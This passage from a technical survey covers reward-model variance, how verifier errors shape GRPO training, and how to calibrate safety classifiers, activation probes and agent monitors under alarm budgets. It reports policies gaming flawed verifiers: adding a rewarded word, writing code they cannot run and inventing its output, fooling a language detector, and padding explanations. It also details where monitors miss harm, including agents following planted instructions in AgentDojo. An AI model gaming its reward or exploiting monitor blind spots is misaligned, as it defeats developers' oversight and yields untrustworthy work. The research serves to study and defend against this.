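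When Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was trained with this perfectly accurate reward model, the true reward rose significantly more slowly than with less accurate ones. For the first few epochs, even training directly on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models. In longer runs, the imperfect models' advantage faded, and the true reward sometimes fell.

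The table shows how three properties of the six reward models correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy here is measured on the starting policy's own answers. The combined measure averages the variance with accuracy on those answers and on a fixed set.

| Setting | Variance | Accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
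| Pythia-1B, first tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The 0.83 correlation for variance is the highest of four fairly different results. The low and negative correlations for accuracy are also partly due to the artificial sixth model, which has perfect accuracy by design. The experiments show that variance matters, but six reward models are too few to determine how much it matters among ordinary ones.

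### A different best reward model for each policy

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on which answers the policy is likely to give. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to answer A and another only to answer B, and both answers are good. A policy that almost never produces B would get nearly the same score every time from the second reward model, so it would learn very slowly. The first reward model would cause the same problem for a policy that almost never produces A.

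Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several policies. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of the policies, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on a fixed set | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 86.0% | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
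| RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The most accurate reward model was clearly the best for one policy, about equal to the best for another, and the worst for the third. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and its own score rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate to increase true reward much.

### Whether normalising the scores solves the problem

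Razin and colleagues mostly used RLOO, a training method that subtracts an average from the scores but does not rescale them for each prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of answers. If a reward model shrinks every score on a prompt a thousandfold, this division cancels the shrinkage. GRPO should therefore remove most of the artificial sixth reward model's handicap, though Razin and colleagues did not test this. In a different setting, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that changing the weight of a small extra reward tenfold made no consistent difference to the normalised values.

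The division cannot help when all the scores in a group are equal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are right, the size of the update is proportional to

$$\sigma^2\ \text{without the division,} \qquad \sigma\ \text{with it,} \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

When one of eight answers is right, the variance of the rewards is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 when four are right. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore narrows the gap between the two groups without closing it. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, both values are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a large set of maths problems. AI judges that often give tied scores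 would cause the same problem on open-ended questions.

The division also amplifies noise. If a reward model's scores for a group differ by only 0.01, and most of that is random error, GRPO gives these differences as much weight as real ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the scores came from an ordinary reward model. The division can be useful with reliable right-or-wrong rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found the most consistent gains from it midway through training on maths problems.

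Razin and colleagues repeated one experiment, the comparison of public reward models across policies, with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, the gain in true reward still ranged from 0.067 to 0.131 depending on the reward model. For Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, which is within the variation between runs. So normalising does not make all reward models equally good, but the choice of reward model may matter less for some policies.

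### Why no fixed weighting of errors works

A benchmark that gives more weight to errors on the best answers would still need different weights for different starting policies, optimisation strengths (η) and reward models, because the formula for the trained policy implies that the right weight for an error on answer y is roughly proportional to π₀(y)e^{ηr(y)}. In the table of three reward models, the one that reverses the best 30% beats the one with 19% accuracy when η = 10 but loses to it when η = 20, so any fixed set of weights that ranks one above the other is wrong at one of those strengths.

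Hand criticised AUROC because it weights costs differently for each classifier, even though the costs don't depend on the classifier. With reward models, the weights have to differ, because each reward model leads the policy to different answers.

A developer who knows the policy and the planned strength η can reweight an existing test set by e^{ηr(y)}, but this reduces the effective sample size. If the scores are evenly spread, 1,000 reweighted answers are about as informative as 200 unweighted ones at η = 10, and 20 at η = 100. Reweighting also cannot reveal errors on answers missing from the test set. A short training run can reveal these errors if people label samples of the new policy's answers at several points during the run.

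## Verifier errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Training on a verifier's scores can cause the same kind of overoptimisation as training on a learned reward model. Some verifier errors only slow training down, while others ruin the policy even if they are rare at first.

### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a policy gives eight answers, three of which are right.

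| Verifier's error | Advantage of accepted answers | Advantage of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (3 accepted) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false acceptance (4 accepted) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One false rejection (2 accepted) | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A false acceptance raises the wrong answer's advantage from −0.77 to +1.00, the same as the right answers' advantage. A false rejection lowers a right answer's advantage from +1.29 to −0.58, so training makes that answer less likely.

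### Random errors

Let a be the false acceptance rate and d the false rejection rate. If the errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − d on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - d$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores whether answers are right, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

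Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where J is the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy therefore improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is 0 and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the final result. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

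They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test results. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
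| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When J was 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections, and the formula J/σ may explain why. At the starting accuracy, σ is 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so the learning signal is 2.3 times stronger with false rejections. Under the same formula, false rejections become more harmful than false acceptances once the policy gets more than half of its answers right. The relative harm of the two kinds of error therefore changes as the policy improves, even when the errors are random.

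These runs were too short to show whether training with a noisy verifier eventually catches up. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by noting that full recovery assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward.

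Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most optimistic evidence in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for a random share of groups. The average validation reward was within 1 percentage point of the clean-verifier result with 20% of groups inverted, and about 2 points below it with 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be larger than 1 point.

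Inverting the verifier's results for a whole group may be an especially mild kind of error. If all eight answers are right, they still get equal rewards after the inversion, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A single false rejection in that group would give the rejected answer an advantage of −2.65. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted whole groups and 0.900 with the clean verifier, though only two runs used individual errors. They also drew new errors each time a question came up, so the policy had no consistent mistake to learn.

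### Systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or answer. For example, a verifier might reject every answer in a certain format or accept every answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to avoid or produce that property, so the error rates change during training.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Sums have exact answers, so they could add errors to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

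| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
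| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the policy first had to learn to avoid the rejected format. This was true even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but a developer who wanted answers in English would not consider the result a success.

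Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. Accuracy plateaued well below its level with a perfect verifier under the 10% tolerance and "Certainly" conditions, and it collapsed under "python". The policies trained with "Certainly" added the word but still mostly reasoned correctly, while those trained with "python" wrote code they could not run and then made up its output.

The same kind of error can have both effects. Suppose 20% of a policy's ordinary answers are right and the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word. Ordinary answers get an average reward of 0.2 and answers with the word get 1, so training makes the word more common, along with the style of answer that usually contains it. If 5% of answers in that style are right, accuracy falls towards 5%. If 30% are right, accuracy rises towards 30% and then stops, because every answer now gets a reward of 1 and GRPO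 has no differences in reward to learn from.

The random-error model cannot predict such a collapse. A verifier that accepts all right answers and a fraction a of wrong ones has J = 1 − a, which is never negative. If 10% of wrong answers contain the word at the start of training, J is 0.9, and the model predicts nearly normal learning.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues propose two predictors, how often the trigger appears before training and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is

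$$C(t) = \text{average of } A^*(y) \text{ over answers } y \text{ that contain trigger } t$$

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

They tested 51 three-word triggers, each in a separate training run, and published four examples.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Accuracy after training |
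|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The outcome may depend on whether the trigger spreads before the policy learns to solve the sums, because after that ordinary answers also earn the reward and the trigger no longer helps.

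Gupta and Joshi summarise this as the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency, but the product is a poor guide to the results, and the two predictors are more useful separately. The product is 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017 for the four triggers. The trigger at −0.008 had the best result, the one at −0.017 had the worst, and the two with positive values fell in between.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers close to the true value, whether above or below it, with one that accepted close answers on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted half the range but led to worse policies, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the policy towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

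These experiments used artificial triggers and a narrow task, so they show what can happen but not how often. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

### Reconciling studies of real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi found that separating the types of error resolves most of the apparent conflict between researchers who call imperfect verifiers good enough and those who call noisy data destructive. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark even with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered the score by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still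 0.4.

Verifiers differ in whether they mainly reject right answers or accept wrong ones. On one set of maths answers, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. False rejections are usually the safer error, but they still hurt training. In another study, correcting such errors raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%. AI judges can do much more harm, because some accept answers for superficial features that a policy can learn to produce without solving the problem.

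### Leaky test suites

False acceptances that repeat every time do not always harm the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 Python tasks with one of two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and let many wrong programs through, while the stricter set had about 105 per task. Each set was used in five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same.

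The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 new problems, scored with strict tests, the models trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong verifier, but with very little effect on performance.

Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests in these runs. About 48% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%), and many of the rest failed because the stricter tests were faulty. The share of false acceptances among rewarded programs did not grow during training, either in these runs or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test for one of those two models could easily have missed a moderate increase.

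The policy may have had nothing general to learn from these errors. In the largest group of repeated false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already produced similar wrong results. The word "python" earned the reward on every question, whereas a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task is useless on the next. The tasks were short and the models were small, so a stronger model might still find a trick that works across many test suites.

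Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, directly tested how much shared errors matter. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem. This kept the false acceptance rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

| Wrong answer accepted on | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong, after training | True accuracy |
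|---|---|---|
| One problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The share was about 12.8% before training. When the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 teaches the model to avoid it, but this correction disappears when the verifier accepts that answer on all 64. The second row is an average of ten very different runs, one of which collapsed, and the median share was 11%. The size of the effect also depended on the learning rate, but more sharing led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training was stable.

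### Why a fixed price per error fails

Weighting false acceptances more heavily than false rejections avoids treating all verifier errors alike, but it would still get some comparisons between verifiers wrong. A developer could, for example, count a false acceptance as ten times as bad as a false rejection and choose the verifier with the lowest weighted total. This would favour strict verifiers, which is often sensible.

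The one-sided verifier is the clearest counterexample, because it led to a worse policy than the two-sided verifier even though its errors have a lower total cost. The two-sided verifier accepts every wrong answer that the one-sided verifier accepts, and neither rejects a right answer. The one-sided verifier's total cost is therefore lower whatever fixed cost is assigned to accepting each wrong answer.

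The harm an error does also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues used the "python" verifier to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote "python", and it learned normally. The same verifier had reduced the other Qwen model's accuracy to 0.6%. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

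Policy regret is still the relevant measure of a verifier's errors, but a developer cannot calculate it by adding up errors on a fixed set of answers. Ranking verifiers by accuracy does not avoid this problem, because accuracy also gives each error a fixed weight.

### What an audit should measure

Developers can estimate before training where a verifier will wrongly accept programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances during training. It did not measure the damage from these errors, since accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

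Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, suggests generating faulty answers on purpose and looking for those that a verifier accepts but a stricter one rejects. Of 60 such maths answers, an open-source checker accepted ten, all with the same kind of fault, and a stricter checker accepted none. However, the stricter checker could read only 76% of all the test answers, compared with 90% for the first. A team that tightens a verifier should therefore check how many correct answers the new version starts to reject.

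In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the type of damage. The policies they trained explained why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly how good each explanation was. Before training, they measured each flawed verifier's selection error (the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations) and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. The policy's true score was 0.731 at the start.

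| Verifier | Selection error | Scores on average | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Correct | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | Too low | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | Too low | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons | 0.21 | Too high | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The verifier with outdated rules often gave the wrong score but rarely the wrong order, so it did no harm. With the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons, the policy learned to list nearly every possible reason. Verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, given the same selection error and the same share of useful training steps. Verifiers that scored too high were again worse in a second implementation, but the amount of damage was very different. This kind of audit may therefore help to rule out dangerous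 verifiers, but it can't yet quantify the loss.

A better audit would start with the policy's own answers. A team could have a trusted checker examine a sample of accepted answers, then group the false acceptances by shared pattern. For each pattern, the team would record how often it appears, on how many questions it earns the reward, and whether answers with it are right more or less often than others. A common pattern that works on most questions and usually comes with wrong answers should be repaired first, even if it accounts for few of the errors. The repair may not need to be perfect. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept "python" only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it.

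An audit before training can miss patterns that appear later, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's answers at the start and end of training and tracking true reward alongside the training reward. Training can also include trusted checks. In the arithmetic experiments, a perfect verifier on every tenth step overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step.

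## Safety classifiers and monitors under an alarm budget

A verifier's errors do damage because the policy learns from them. Safety classifiers and monitors usually leave the model unchanged, so their errors do damage by letting harm through or by raising false alarms that interrupt users or take up reviewers' time. Operators often limit false alarms by setting an alarm budget, the largest share of harmless cases they can tolerate flagging.

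### Two ways to set the threshold

An operator with an alarm budget chooses the threshold that catches the most harm without exceeding the budget. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) traces it to a basic result about hypothesis tests. The alternative is to declare the benefit of a catch and the cost of a false alarm, then maximise the difference. Gao describes both rules. Leaving out the cost of running the monitor, they are

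$$\max_t\; h(t)\ \text{ subject to } f(t)\le\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_t\; B\,h(t)-C\,f(t)$$

where h and f are, as before, the shares of harmful and harmless cases flagged, now at threshold t, α is the budget, and B and C are the declared benefit and cost.

The two rules agree for a particular range of cost ratios. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and a monitor has four possible thresholds.

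| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 999 | 80 | 36 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 92 | 333 |
| 10% | 9,990 | 95 | 1,665 |

An operator with a 1% budget picks the second threshold. So does one who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because 36 false alarms are worth one more catch and 333 are not. Any cost ratio between 36 and 333 leads to the same choice. If the threshold can vary continuously, the matching ratio is

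$$\frac{C_M}{C_{FA}}=\frac{1-b}{b\,s}$$

where b is again the base rate and s is the slope of h against f at the budget.

An alarm budget therefore implies a cost ratio, which depends on how common harmful conversations are in the traffic. If they were ten times as common, the same 1% budget would match ratios between about 3.6 and 33. Some budgets match no ratio. For example, if the second threshold caught only 58 harmful conversations, moving to it from the first would add 300 false alarms per extra catch, while moving from the second to the third would add only 118. Anyone willing to move to the second threshold would then go on to the third, so no cost ratio would make the second the best choice.

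Budgets are useful when people cannot put a number on the costs of errors. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the examples of anxiety and pain caused by errors in medical tests. Staffing may also determine the budget, since reviewers can read only a limited number of cases.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, weighted the two kinds of error instead. Their classifiers are meant to flag requests that ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of two error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, how bad a single miss is relative to a single false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, there are 999 harmless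 requests for each attack, so a miss counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight.

### Activation probes

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, how likely a request is to be harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers train the probe on labelled conversations without changing the language model.

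Probes need little computation because they use activations the model already produces. Kramár and colleagues say that having a second, comparably capable language model read everything could double the cost. By contrast, the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has about 350,000 parameters and works on a model with 501 billion.

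Gao points out that a probe has no information beyond what is in the text, because the model computes its activations from the text. In practice, a probe can still beat a text monitor that is too small, or has too little training data, to find the same pattern.

### High AUROC and few catches

Gao tested probes on four prediction tasks. The first was to recognise high-stakes requests. The second was to predict, before a small Llama model answered a request, whether it would refuse. The third, in a test environment for agents with tools called AgentDojo, was to predict whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read. The fourth was to predict whether a web agent would fail its task.

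Each task had a text monitor, a probe and a combination of the two. Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false alarm rate within a budget of 5% or 10%, and kept those thresholds fixed for the test. The table shows the share of positive cases caught, with the actual false alarm rate in brackets.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
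|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes requests | Combined | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
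| AgentDojo | Probe on the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo | Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |

Adding a probe clearly helped with the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, it raised the share caught by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 points for refusals. The gains were smaller at 10%, and the gain for high-stakes requests could be due to chance. About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test had also appeared in the training data, but most of the gain remained when Gao left them out. Gao had set a standard in advance of catching 80% of cases at both budgets, and neither combined monitor met it.

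On AgentDojo, the probe with the highest AUROC, 0.92, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because this AUROC compares single attempts while the catch rates count whole cases with up to ten attempts. Still, a probe can rank cases well overall and catch nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below every harmful case. AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, is then 0.95, but any threshold that flags less than 5% of the harmless cases catches no harmful ones.

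At the 10% setting, the other AgentDojo monitors exceeded their budget, flagging between 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the last-token probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising as many false alarms as it did (14 in 75 cases), so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. At the 5% setting, every correct alarm came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the text monitor flagged 14.3% of harmless cases, compared with 2.7% overall. The test had only 38 unsafe cases, and Gao had required 40 in advance, so Gao labels its support insufficient.

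For the web agent, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but there were too few harmless calibration cases to set either threshold with the required confidence, so the monitors never raised an alarm. Gao counts this as abstention rather than success, because a monitor that flags nothing always has a false alarm rate of zero.

Gao also trained a refusal probe to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Selecting by AUROC would have rejected the more useful probe. However, the evidence for this kind of training is weak because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% budget caught far fewer cases than the original.

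### Steps, runs and tasks

A monitor that scores every step of a run has a new chance of a false alarm at each one. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of setting it off, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

$$1-0.95^{10}=40.1\%$$

If a monitor flags 5% of steps and the steps are independent, it flags at least one step in 64.2% of 20-step runs. Real steps are seldom independent, so the rate per step is not enough to work out the rate per run. For ten-step runs, the rate per run can range from 5%, if the same runs set off the monitor at every step, to 50%, if no run has more than one alarm. With independent steps, an operator who wants to flag no more than 5% of ten-step runs needs a rate of about 0.5% per step.

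A simpler solution is to set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless run. The budget should count the unit that an alarm affects, such as runs if an alarm stops the run, or tasks if a reviewer looks at all the attempts together. Gao counted up to ten attempts at an AgentDojo task as one case. With only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 35.7% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 19.4% for three attempts and 5.3% for ten. More attempts make a high score on a harmless case more likely, which raises the threshold. The single-attempt version had only 14 unsafe cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

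Alfano and colleagues set their threshold per run, although their probe scores every token and half of their runs are longer than about 19,000 tokens. With a 5% budget, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test runs and caught 93.1% of harmful passages (single requests, actions or explanations within a run). It also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages. That is higher than the rate for harmless runs, even though a passage has fewer chances to trigger a false alarm, because many harmless passages occur in harmful runs. The probe flagged 21.0% of those passages, compared with 0.8% of passages in harmless runs. Some of these alarms may be correct, since many of the flagged passages looked harmful when the researchers read them.

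A monitor that performs well on complete answers may not perform well on an answer the model is still writing. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested the same monitors in both settings.

| Monitor | AUROC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Harmless answers flagged during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
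| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% |

The fine-tuned text monitor had almost the highest AUROC but clearly performed worst while answers were still being written. The probe with the lower AUROC of the two caught slightly more harmful answers than the other probe and raised about a fifth as many false alarms.

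### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator has scores for m harmless cases and flags only what scores above the highest of them. The true false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m cases happened to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless traffic. The chance of that is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, it must be at most 0.05, so

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95}=58.4$$

At least 59 cases are therefore needed. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Gao had only 23 for the web agent. The cases must be independent, so 59 steps from the same run are not enough. Meeting the minimum does not ensure that the monitor catches any harm.

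With exactly 59 cases, the threshold is higher than it needs to be. The expected false alarm rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, which leaves most of the 5% budget unused. With more data, Gao could lower the threshold, using the second-highest score with 100 cases or the twelfth-highest with 372.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare a high-probability guarantee like Gao's with one that keeps the false alarm rate within the budget on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If the threshold flags k of n harmless calibration cases, the weaker rule requires

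$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

For a 5% budget, 19 cases are enough. But if the operator uses the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the true rate is above 5%. That is a high risk for an operator who calibrates once and then runs the monitor for a year.

Schirmer and colleagues tested a simple monitor. A separate model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. They calibrated it on whole outputs, so the number of steps did not inflate the false alarm rate. Both guarantees held on maths solutions and on conversations with harmful content. They compared this monitor with e-valuators, which fit a separate statistical model for each step. One version exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on solutions by Mistral 7B, a small language model. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong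 solutions but caught them much later, whereas the fixed-threshold monitor raised alarms about halfway through.

Calibration cannot make up for uninformative scores. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers when the scoring model had been trained for that data set, but less than 80% of harmful conversations when the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitor on maths solutions by Mistral 7B. With an alarm budget of about 30%, it caught over 90% of wrong solutions using the scoring model, but around half using the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own tokens.

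Calibration also cannot help if the scores are too coarse. If a monitor in Pramod and colleagues' misuse benchmark gives 20% of harmless runs the top rating of 10, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 20% of harmless runs. In one half of the benchmark, a monitor that read the whole conversation could not get this rate below 63%, so it had no usable threshold at a 10% budget.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit misses instead of false alarms. The operator sets the largest acceptable miss rate, and the method finds the threshold that meets it with as few false alarms as possible. This could suit a classifier for pathogen questions, where misses matter most. This version needs harmful calibration cases, which are harder to collect than harmless ones, and a low miss rate can come with many false alarms.

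### Calibration data and real traffic

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases resemble the traffic the monitor will receive. The false alarm rates reported by Alfano and colleagues show how much can change when they don't. The table uses the same probe and the same 5% setting throughout.

| Source of the harmless runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% |
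| Synthetic test runs | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Data from Handshake, a vendor | 9.6% |
| Data from Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost 9 points. Even without it, the rates differ by a factor of 17. An operator whose customers mostly write ordinary code could lower the threshold and catch more harm, while one whose customers work in security might have to raise it.

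*Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security detector for language models, includes a check for this problem. It uses one threshold for all data sets, with a false-alarm budget of 1%, on the grounds that users start to ignore or bypass a detector that exceeds it. It also reports the spread of the thresholds that would meet the budget on each data set separately. A wide spread means that a single threshold is wrong for some data sets. Another option is to measure after release, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does. It uses the share of real traffic refused in the first week of deployment, which is an upper limit on the share wrongly refused.

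### Alarms that come too early or too late

An alarm is of little use after the harm is done. In the phishing run described earlier, the agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues call the stretch between these two points the harm window. It begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the harmful goal. They give a monitor credit for a harmful run only if the first alarm falls inside the window:

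$$\max\; P(t^*\in W\mid\text{harmful})\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{any alarm}\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha$$

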